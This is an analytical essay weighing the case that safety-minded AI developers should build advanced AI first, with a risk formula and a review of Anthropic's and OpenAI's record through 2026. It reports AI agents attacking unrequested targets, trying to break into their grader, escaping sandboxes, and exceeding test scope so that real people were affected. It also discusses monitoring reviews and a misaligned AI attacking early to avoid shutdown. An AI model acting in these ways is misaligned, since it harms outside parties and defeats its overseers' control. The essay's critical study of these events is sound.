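# The argument that safety-minded developers must build advanced AI first, and how to assess the capabilities it requires

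## The argument and who makes it

The build-first argument is that safety-minded developers should build advanced artificial intelligence before less careful rivals do. Its defenders believe that the technology is dangerous, that someone will build it anyway, and that a great deal depends on who builds it first. Executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI companies, have argued along these lines, as have officials who want the United States to reach advanced AI before China. Critics reply that each developer who acts on the argument adds another competitor to the race.

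### The basic concepts

The AI these developers want to build is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary, which matters in a race because the definition sets the finish line. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that definition and still be worse than humans at many jobs. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set a higher standard, requiring systems to match the most competent humans in every cognitive capacity and domain. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

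The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and also the developers who make them. A lead is the number of months before the nearest rival reaches the leading developer's current capability. If one company finishes a system in January and its closest competitor matches it in July, the lead is six months. Some analysts prefer a different measure. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months of research.

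Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It differs from misuse, in which a person uses a working system to do harm, and it explains why a well-meaning developer can still cause a disaster. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a recent example involving OpenAI's systems. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could cause a catastrophe.

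In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Amodei reports that this has begun across the industry and that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. This makes a small lead more important to the build-first argument. If each better system speeds up the next round of research, a developer who is three months ahead may be much further ahead a year later.

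### Five premises

Written out, with "we" standing for whichever developer or government is making the case, the argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build advanced AI soon, whatever we do.
2. It matters greatly who builds it first.
3. We would build it more safely, or use it better, than the rivals who would otherwise be first.
4. If we try to be first, we can be.
5. Our trying does not itself raise the danger by more than it saves.

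The conclusion needs all of these premises. Amodei (2026) comes close to stating premise 1 in *The Adolescence of Technology* when he calls humanity's passage through powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". But premise 1 requires more than inevitability. A developer whose nearest rival is ten years behind can take most of those ten years, even if the rival is certain to get there eventually. Premise 1 therefore depends on how close the rivals are and whether they are racing at all.

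Premise 2 depends on what the leading developer can do with its lead. It might influence how others build, stop or dominate its rivals, or use the extra time to make AI safe. If none of these works, the careless rival finishes its own system some months later and creates the danger anyway. Each use also requires an AI system with particular abilities, so testing premise 2 means asking what those abilities are and whether anyone has checked for them.

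Premise 3 compares both how well different actors would use AI and how well they would keep it under control. A democratic government might put AI to better uses than a dictatorship would but be no better at controlling it. The people making these comparisons are also judging themselves. Outsiders can test their judgment by asking how a developer would use a lead and what evidence would commit it to using the lead that way.

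Premises 1 and 4 are in tension because rivals must be close enough to make waiting dangerous, yet far enough behind, or slow enough, for us to beat them. Whether both premises can hold depends on the size of our lead in the abilities that premise 2 requires, and a general ranking of models may not show that lead.

A new competitor also speeds up the race by bringing in money and talent, giving the others a reason to hurry, and developing techniques they can copy. Amodei (2026) concedes part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A developer could therefore be right about the other four premises and still do harm on balance, so testing premise 5 means asking whether racing makes everyone less safe, and by how much.

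Because the argument is conditional, a developer should be able to work out from it when to stop. A 2023 post, *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, called on companies to publish their reasons for building AGI, along with the specific, verifiable observations that would make them strongly consider giving it up. Amodei has since said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely, but he did not say what observations would lead it to believe that.

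### The versions, and how people slide between them

In the company version of the argument, the fear is that a rival developer, often one in the same country, will cut corners on safety or keep the power of AI to itself. In the state version, the fear is mostly about how a rival authoritarian government, nearly always China's, would use the AI it built.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have set out the state version most carefully, in order to attack it. They find that it rests on four assumptions: building AGI soon is technically feasible; whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the whole world; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage; and some other state is already racing or probably will. Racing here means choosing actions mainly to reach a given AI capability before others do.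 A state that races therefore avoids any rule that would slow its own developers, and tries to slow everyone else's.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to show why racing looks compelling. Suppose a country racing alone gets 4 and the country that held back gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. Whatever the other side does, racing gives a country a higher payoff (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), although both end up worse off if they race than if they hold back. Only the order of the numbers matters. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and they reject it as a model of AI competition because they think its defenders understate the downsides of racing and ignore how one side's racing provokes the other's. None of the four assumptions covers those downsides. In terms of the five premises, supporters of the state version usually leave out premise 5.

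The argument can also rest on either national self-interest or morality. In the self-interested version, the United States should race because losing would be bad for the United States. A strategist in Beijing could make the same case with the countries swapped. In the moral version, the United States should race because an American victory would be better for the world, which is harder to show. Only the moral version supports the claim that a careful builder benefits everyone by winning.

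A weaker claim, often made alongside these two, is that a safety-minded developer need only stay near the frontier, without being first. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants its AI model Claude to have, call the company's position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they write, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave that ground to developers who care less about safety. They refer to "labs" in the plural and don't claim there that Anthropic must be first. They argue that being at the frontier allows a developer to study the most capable models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. This claim is easier to defend because it relies less on premises 2 and 4. It still depends on premise 5, because a strong company close behind the leader also gives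 the leader a reason to hurry.

People slide from one version of the argument to another, and the versions sometimes differ very little. If influence grows with rank, a developer that wanted only a place near the front always has a reason to try for first place. Amodei writes that his strategy works to some extent for a company that is not leading, and works better for one that is. By September 2026, Karpf (2026), a critic of Anthropic, had written in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was "currently winning" the race.

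The shift from companies to countries matters more in politics. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI has protected its own interests with a claim about nations, opposing certain regulations, including rules on the use of copyrighted material, by saying that they would hurt America's chances against China. In September 2026, a similar shift was used against a company's proposal. Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and reporters asked President Trump about it the next day. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins", and added that winning would help to deal with the risks. Amodei's proposal was largely about American companies coordinating with one another, but Trump's reply was about competition with China.

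Evidence for one version of the argument does not necessarily support another. If a Chinese lead would be a disaster, some democratic country should stay ahead, but that does not establish which of its companies should be in front. When one American company overtakes another, the American lead grows only by as much as the best American system has improved. The word "lead" is also ambiguous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what China would be leading in, and observes that one country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

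### From 2015 to late 2026

The company version of the argument is older than OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the exchange, which came out in a later lawsuit between the two men. Altman's case contains premises 1 to 3, though he gave no reason for thinking Google the worse builder. Musk gave one in February 2016, writing that a victory for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The fear was of concentrated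 power at least as much as of accidents. The tone also changed quickly. In November 2015 Greg Brockman, another founder, had wanted OpenAI to move the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Three months later Musk was warning that without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). In it, OpenAI said that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough and that the company had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities. Because a late race to AGI might leave no time for adequate safety precautions, OpenAI also voluntarily committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success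 within two years.

The promise follows from premise 3. If the rival who would otherwise be first is just as careful, there is no safety reason to beat it and a strong reason to avoid a race. But OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a rival was value-aligned or who would estimate its chances, and the obvious candidate for both jobs was OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as one of the features of the company's structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

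Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei's account begins with doubt about whether to work on AI at all, which gave way to the view that the size of the risk depends on how developers build. On this view, a company that built carefully could lower the risk from everyone's systems as well as its own, through what Amodei calls a race to the top. The plan put two safety-minded companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, in competition with each other.

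By July 2023 Musk had a new AI company, xAI. Hagy (2023) described Musk and Altman, who agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, as racing each other to build a superintelligence that would serve human interests. Eight years earlier they had used the same reasoning as partners, against Google. Premise 3 is a comparison, so it cannot be true of both sides. If Musk and Altman each believe that their own company would build AI more safely than the other's, at least one of them is wrong, but both will still race.

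On 26 April 2026 OpenAI issued a new set of principles. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods in which the company must work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. The principles leave out the charter's promise to stop competing, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That is a natural reading of the omission, but OpenAI did not say it was withdrawing the charter, which was still on its website in June. Desmarais also quotes a blog post from April in which Altman likened AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and wrote that the only answer was to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring. If that can be done, premise 2 is much weaker, because it matters less who is first.

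In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, which Altman and Musk publicly endorsed. Amodei described Anthropic's position as a middle way between not building AI, which would forgo its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast, which would be reckless.

### Amodei's two statements on being first

In a follow-up essay of November 2026, Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as both infeasible and undesirable, and the first reason given is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Within a few paragraphs of this, Amodei denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Amodei says the aim is to set an example of responsible practice and let the pull of talent, customers and publicity spread it to other companies.

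The two positions are compatible if they concern different rivals. One can hold that the democracies together must stay ahead of China and also that no single company in them needs to beat the rest. On that reading, Amodei accepts the build-first argument for states but rejects it for companies, in favour of the weaker claim about staying near the frontier.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, doesn't accept the denial. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he writes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top as well, that Amodei admits this, and that the company thereby draws others into both races. "Admits" is too strong. Amodei grants that leading gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also speeds up the field, and he calls this a real tension. Mowshowitz's second point is stronger. He notes that, by Amodei's own account,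 a company can set an example from second place. If so, the race to the top cannot by itself explain why Anthropic should be first.

The state version could still explain it, but the two statements then start to conflict. According to Bauschard, Amodei's September essay allows the democracies to slow down only by as much as their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. American companies with a two-year lead could take their time and still be first, but if the lead were two months, keeping an authoritarian state from building AI first would require very nearly the rush that Amodei disclaims.

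## Why being first is not enough by itself

Building advanced AI first makes the world safer only if the first system, or the position it gives its developer, lowers the risk from the systems that follow. Suppose a careful developer finishes a system in January, and it works as intended. A careless rival still has its chips, researchers and plans, and it finishes its own system in July. Unless something has changed in the meantime, the rival's system is as dangerous as it would have been if the careful developer had never existed.

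Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, described this gap in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a chat from September 2021. He knew of nothing a few cooperating projects could do to keep somebody else from building AGI "and killing everyone 3 months or 2 years later". In his scenario, DeepMind builds AGI first and holds back, and another developer follows about a year later and may do the same. Then the technology reaches less worried companies, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal the code from one another, and one of them runs it at full power. Yudkowsky thought the time gained by the careful developers was worth having, but that it wouldn't prevent the disaster, because an AI powerful enough to stop the next group would be too hard to align in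 the time available.

Even solving alignment might not make being first enough. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd imagines a world in which AGIs reliably obey their owners, the number of owners grows, and eventually one of them orders an attack. A commenter argued that if whoever attacks first can win, the first careful developer could already have used the same abilities to stop everyone else. Herd agreed that the abilities are the same, but replied that more ethical people are slower to use them.

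In *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023), Otto Barten argued that aligning one powerful AI would create a lot of value but would not reduce the risk of human extinction, unless that AI stopped everyone else from building a dangerous one or could defend against dangerous ones indefinitely. Barten doubted both and preferred regulation that limits who can build advanced AI. A reader objected that even one aligned AGI could help to detect and prevent others, which would make the world a lot safer without removing the risk completely. The reader is right that protection can be partial, so the build-first argument depends on how much protection being first provides.

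### The missing premise

The argument therefore needs a premise that its supporters often leave out: the developer's system will be able to do something that reduces the danger from later systems by more than building it adds, and the developer will actually use it to do so. The required capability is what an AI system must be able to do for its developer to achieve the stated purpose of being first. Having that capability is not enough, because an AI that could repair every flaw in a country's power grid protects nobody until the grid's operators give it access.

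Amodei warns that holding back could hand AI to authoritarian powers, but an authoritarian government can still build or steal a system after a safety-minded developer has built one. Advocates of building first still have to explain what the earlier system would do about that. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, notes that versions of Anthropic's "calculated bet" appear all over the company's website. The bet has a similar gap, because it doesn't specify how capable a model the company needs for the research and policy influence it hopes to gain.

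*Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* listed four reasons a developer might have: a less careful lab would otherwise build AGI first; a world with several competing AGIs might be dangerous; other nations, specifically China, are competing; and researchers need to work with large models to align larger ones. Only the last describes anything the developer would do with its system. The others explain why it would be bad for someone else to be first, but not why a rival would be less dangerous if it came second.

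Critics of the argument can miss this premise too. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which a group of academics and technologists including Steven Pinker and Judea Pearl signed in November 2026, objects that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The warning and the race are consistent if being first would remove enough of the danger from everyone else's systems. To give this answer, though, Anthropic would have to explain how its system would reduce that danger and provide evidence that it would work.

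### How much protection is enough

A simple calculation shows when being first is enough. The numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Let *a* be the chance that our system causes a catastrophe and *b* the chance that the rival's does. Let *k* be the protective effect, the share of the risk from the rival's later system that being first removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

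If we abstain, the risk is *b*. If we build first, the world escapes only if neither system causes a catastrophe. The chance that ours does not is 1 − *a*. Being first cuts the risk from the rival's system to (1 − *k*)*b*, so the total is:

risk if we build first = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − (1 − *k*)*b*)

If *a* = 10% and *b* = 20%, our system is half as risky as the rival's, and abstaining leaves a risk of 20%. Building first raises the risk to 28% if being first has no protective effect (*k* = 0), because the world then faces two dangerous systems instead of one. With *k* = 0.5 the risk is 19%, slightly better than abstaining, and with *k* = 1 it is 10%.

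The break-even point is the value of *k* at which the two choices are equally risky. Setting the formula equal to *b* and rearranging gives (1 − *k*)*b* = (*b* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), and solving for *k* gives:

break-even *k* = [*a*/(1 − *a*)] / [*b*/(1 − *b*)]

The share of the rival's risk that being first must remove is the odds of catastrophe from our system divided by the odds from the rival's. In the example, the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, so being first must remove 44% of the risk from the rival's system before building does any good.

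| Risk from our system (*a*), with the rival's at 20% | Break-even *k* |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.44 |
| 15% | 0.71 |
| 20% | 1.00 |

The case for building first is strongest at the top of the table, where a developer whose system really is ten times safer than its rival's needs only a small protective effect. At the bottom, even complete protection leaves the risk at 20%, and if *a* is greater than *b*, no protective effect is large enough. A developer that underestimates its own risk will also underestimate the *k* it needs. If it put its risk at 5% when it was really 15%, it would think it needed a *k* of 0.21 when it needed 0.71.

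The calculation includes only one rival, but Yudkowsky worried about a series of them. With three rivals at 20% each, abstaining leaves a risk of about 49%, and building first with a *k* of 0.5 against each lowers it to 34%. The break-even *k* falls to 0.14, so having more rivals strengthens the case for building first if the developer can offer some protection. But that protection has to work against every rival, and the remaining risk adds up, reaching 69% with ten rivals and a *k* of 0.5. Keeping the risk low for long requires either a *k* very close to 1 or a limit on how many others can build.

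The calculation also treats the two risks as independent, which probably understates the case for building first, because alignment may turn out to be easy for everyone or hard for everyone. In the extreme case, our system would fail only if the rival's would have failed too. Building first would then leave the risk at 20%, the same as abstaining, even if it had no protective effect, and any protection would lower it.

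The formula also assumes that our racing has no effect on *b*, a simplification that works in the opposite direction. If our racing made the rival hurry and *b* rose from 20% to 25%, building first with a *k* of 0.5 would carry a risk of about 21%, which is worse than abstaining.

Amodei might reject this exercise, since his November essay criticises people who see building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He is right that *a* isn't fixed, because a developer can lower it by taking more care. But the same passage describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". One developer's care doesn't make the others' systems safer unless it somehow affects them, and *k* measures how much it does.

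A developer that builds advanced AI first could make *k* large by influencing other developers, stopping or dominating them, or using its lead for safety research. The research makes the leader's own system safer, but it raises *k* only if the results also make the rival's system less dangerous.

### Absolute and relative requirements

Each purpose requires an AI system that is good enough, but this requirement can be absolute or relative. An absolute requirement depends on the task. For example, once a system can find the flaws in a particular program, a rival's progress doesn't make that task harder. A relative requirement depends on what the rival will have. A system that must protect a bank against the rival's best hacking AI has to improve whenever that AI does.

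Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how both kinds of requirement change over time. The cost of training an AI system to a given standard keeps falling. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As training gets cheaper, more developers can afford any given level of performance, which they call the access effect, and every developer gets more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. In their example, the biggest spender reaches a new capability first, a developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it too. By then the biggest spender has a more capable system.

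The leading developer can stay ahead indefinitely without preventing rivals from building dangerous systems. If a system becomes dangerous once it can design a deadly virus, a rival only has to reach that level, no matter how much better the leader's system is by then. The leader has to put its protection in place between the time it reaches that level and the time the rival does, or be able to defend against the rival's system afterwards.

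Whether a better system can defend against a worse one depends on the offence-defence balance, the relative advantage of attackers and defenders. Pilz and colleagues expect that advanced models could find and fix software flaws before weaker models exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, because even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed by a somewhat weaker one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that Chrome's developers update the browser often, but operators of critical infrastructure are much slower to install fixes, and an attacker needs only one flaw that they have missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for detecting software vulnerabilities may also help malicious users find and exploit them, and that the effect on the balance can be hard to predict.

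An average across these fields would give too optimistic a figure for *k*, because a superintelligent attacker would avoid any weapon that defenders could easily counter. A leader that has made its computers secure may still be helpless against an engineered disease. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre points out that if defence were easier than offence, building defences would make at least as much sense as attacking first. The attacker's choice of weapon makes that condition harder to meet.

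The defenders might, however, face a weaker opponent than they had feared. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025), a misaligned system that expects its developer to shut it down or replace it may gamble on an early attack, even with a low chance of success. The careful developer could also turn a lead in time into a lead in resources if its AI spent the intervening months improving itself and building up industry and defences. A slight lead on tests of ability would not be enough for this, and people would have to trust the AI with a great deal of power.

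A requirement set relative to a rival keeps rising because the rival is also improving. If our system must be six months ahead, then by the time we have built one that is six months ahead of the rival's current system, the rival has a newer one and we have to build again. Occasionally a very small advantage is enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a slightly faster system can take most of the profit. But the trader still has to keep up with every faster competitor. Performance can also reach a point where further improvement is of little use. Followers then catch up, and the leader has to rely on running more copies of its system or on being in a field that favours defence.

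With an absolute requirement, the developer can specify the task in advance, test whether its system can do it, and stop building once it can. When the requirement is relative, passing today's test is only weak evidence that the system will be good enough next year.

Commercial competition also imposes a relative requirement, even on a developer that only wants to stay near the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, examined Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public. On his reading, the company's central plan is recursive self-improvement, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without this. He also finds that Anthropic will host outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. If he is right, the capability Anthropic needs depends on what its competitors build and will keep rising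 as long as theirs does.

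## Leading in order to influence other developers

Influencing competitors requires less of a developer's AI than any other use of a lead. The developer needs to be near the front of the field, where rivals watch what it does and good researchers want to work, but its AI doesn't need any particular capability. This strategy also has a record to examine, because Anthropic has pursued it for about six years, calling it the "race to the top".

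### How the race to the top works

Amodei describes the mechanism in his November essay. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some candidates join because of it and turn down other companies. Amodei asks them to tell those companies why. Once a few have done so, he writes, the companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and journalists sometimes exert the same pressure. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to negotiate an agreement. Anthropic also hopes to influence the field by publishing safety techniques that anyone can use and risk analyses that help the public oversee the whole industry.

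The job-market mechanism should work better for some practices than for others. A rival will copy a practice if losing the recruits would hurt it more than copying would. Publishing a safety policy is cheap and easy to see. Delaying a model by six months is expensive, and a rival that doesn't copy the delay can win customers while it lasts. A rival might also copy only the appearance of a practice, and a job candidate would struggle to tell the difference.

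Amodei concedes that a developer moving from second place to first gains more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on the size of each effect, and nobody has measured either.

Anthropic has not been consistent about whether a company must be ahead to influence others. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange from October 2026 in which Amodei answered a list of criticisms from Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety. Calvin complained that Anthropic had commented "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House announced voluntary commitments by AI companies. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. Taken literally, the comment contradicts his view that a company can still lead by example when it is behind. He did tell Calvin he had repeatedly learned that the race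 to the top is "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. However, several companies can be at the frontier at once, so this does not mean that a company must be first.

### What has spread, and at what cost

The best-known practice to spread is the safety framework, a document that states which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account, but Anthropic's example was not the only cause. The nonprofit evaluator now called METR had been promoting the idea, and the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic was also behind OpenAI at the time, so if its example did bring about the other frameworks, it had that influence without being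 in the lead.

A newer case is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to these evaluators unilaterally, and Amodei notes that the White House accord then advocated similar steps across the industry. He also told Calvin that Anthropic had played a key role in passing SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when regulation was very unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version. Political influence of this kind differs from the race to the top because a law also applies to developers whose recruits don't care about X. Such influence may well be the better argument for having a successful safety-minded company.

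Amodei's list of steps that helped safety and cost Anthropic money also includes strict safeguards against biological misuse, a delay to its Mythos model, a clash with the Department of War and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to act in several cases. Zarkesh (2026) mostly criticizes Anthropic in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, but adds that the company delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

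These sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic means what it says, but not that anyone followed its example. They also have to be weighed against the items on Calvin's list, which include $500 billion in deals for computing power, an in-house chip team and heavy spending on using AI to speed up Anthropic's own research. Amodei called these ordinary business, and wrote that a good fraction of what Calvin criticised follows from the company's theory of change. That seems right, and it means the spending and the acceleration are among the downsides of seeking influence this way.

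There is little evidence from outside Anthropic that the company made its rivals safer. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique that calls the strategy deeply flawed, counts in its favour that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Zarkesh credits the company with setting important precedents for safety and transparency. Both are informed judgments rather than measurements, from critics with no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

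The broad trend in 2026 was toward weaker safety commitments. In July, Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the latest edition of an independent safety ranking, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their AI and had gradually reversed course since 2024. In February, Anthropic had also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which then gives everyone a reason to loosen their commitments further.

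None of this refutes Amodei, who accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom and claims only that his strategy counteracts it. The retreat might have been worse without Anthropic. But the pattern is roughly what we would expect from the mechanism's incentives. Documents that demanded little of developers spread within months, while promises to forgo a commercial or military advantage have been hard to keep, even for Anthropic, whose example the others are meant to copy.

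### Whether Anthropic is the safer developer

Other developers can copy a bad example too, so the strategy depends on premise 3, that the developer is safer than its rivals. The Future of Life Institute's index supports this premise for Anthropic. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the company ranked first of nine developers with a C+ and led in five of the six areas assessed. The Institute graded the companies on public data and information they supplied, so the index is better for comparing policies than for predicting whose AI will go wrong. CA23 considers Anthropic's models obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways.

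Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, disputes that Anthropic was ever the safe company. She argues that it has focused on future catastrophes and neglected present harms, such as the use of Claude in fraud and in the theft of Mexican government data. Her objection is about which harms should count, so a defender of building first could accept it and still make the comparison the argument depends on, that Anthropic is less likely than its rivals to cause a catastrophe.

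The most useful outside check on catastrophic risk is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assesses a report Anthropic wrote in August 2026. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

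The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it redacted nothing and they changed no conclusions. They agreed with the company because its models were weak, and a developer loses that protection as it builds the much stronger models that the build-first argument is about. Any rival with models of similar ability would deserve the same credit. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), similarly accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

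Anthropic's models have also broken into other people's computers during tests of their hacking ability. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude was told it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case, which staff found only after assembling further transcripts to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

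That explanation does not cover a later set of tests, for which the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its Mythos 5 model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. OpenAI's models have done similar things, so such incidents do little to distinguish the two companies. The assessment does show that Anthropic publishes unflattering findings about itself, which is one of the practices it wants other developers to copy.

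Part of the build-first argument is that rivals are less careful, and OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits that claim less well than its earlier conduct did. On 18 August the company announced that it was slowing down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to an incident in which its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and to early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival developers, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises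 it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that a research model had gained limited internet access, and that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until it had dealt with the problem. During the pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful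 behaviour.

A sceptic can discount much of this. OpenAI paused after its own accidents, and more careful developers have fewer accidents. The August pause was also narrower than it sounded. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. A successor to the shelved model came out in mid-November, so the delay lasted weeks. But Anthropic has also paused training after accidents, and a careless rival would not have withheld a planned release for failing an alignment test.

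Anthropic probably leads on documented safety practice. It leads by a wide margin over xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all received failing grades in the index. But premise 3 is a comparison with whoever would otherwise be first, and in late 2026 that is more likely to be OpenAI or Google than Mistral. OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic in the index's risk assessment category because of its broader testing and more varied work with outside testers.

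Success in the race to the top therefore weakens the case for continuing to lead. By the formula in the previous section, a developer whose own system carries a 5% risk must remove about a fifth of a rival's 20% risk to justify building. If the rival has already cut its risk to 10%, the developer must remove nearly half of what remains. Amodei could reply that rivals would slip back without a leader to keep up with. He may be right, but a developer that gives this reply whenever its rivals improve will always have a reason to continue.

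### Trusting rivals when one's work depends on distrusting them

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic now finds it hard to revise its view of its rivals. He joined the company in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team and left about three months before publishing his letter in November 2026. He doesn't doubt his former colleagues' motives, but he worries that if they believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, they will see keeping it ahead as altruistic and start to see any safety principle that threatens its lead as too great a sacrifice. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that risked falling behind. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement.

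Anthropic pushes the frontier partly because it does not trust anyone else to lead. Thinking better of OpenAI would make Anthropic's own acceleration harder to defend, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Zarkesh says individuals are also prone to motivated reasoning, because people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may have done harm. He admits that he did not see the extent of his own until he had left.

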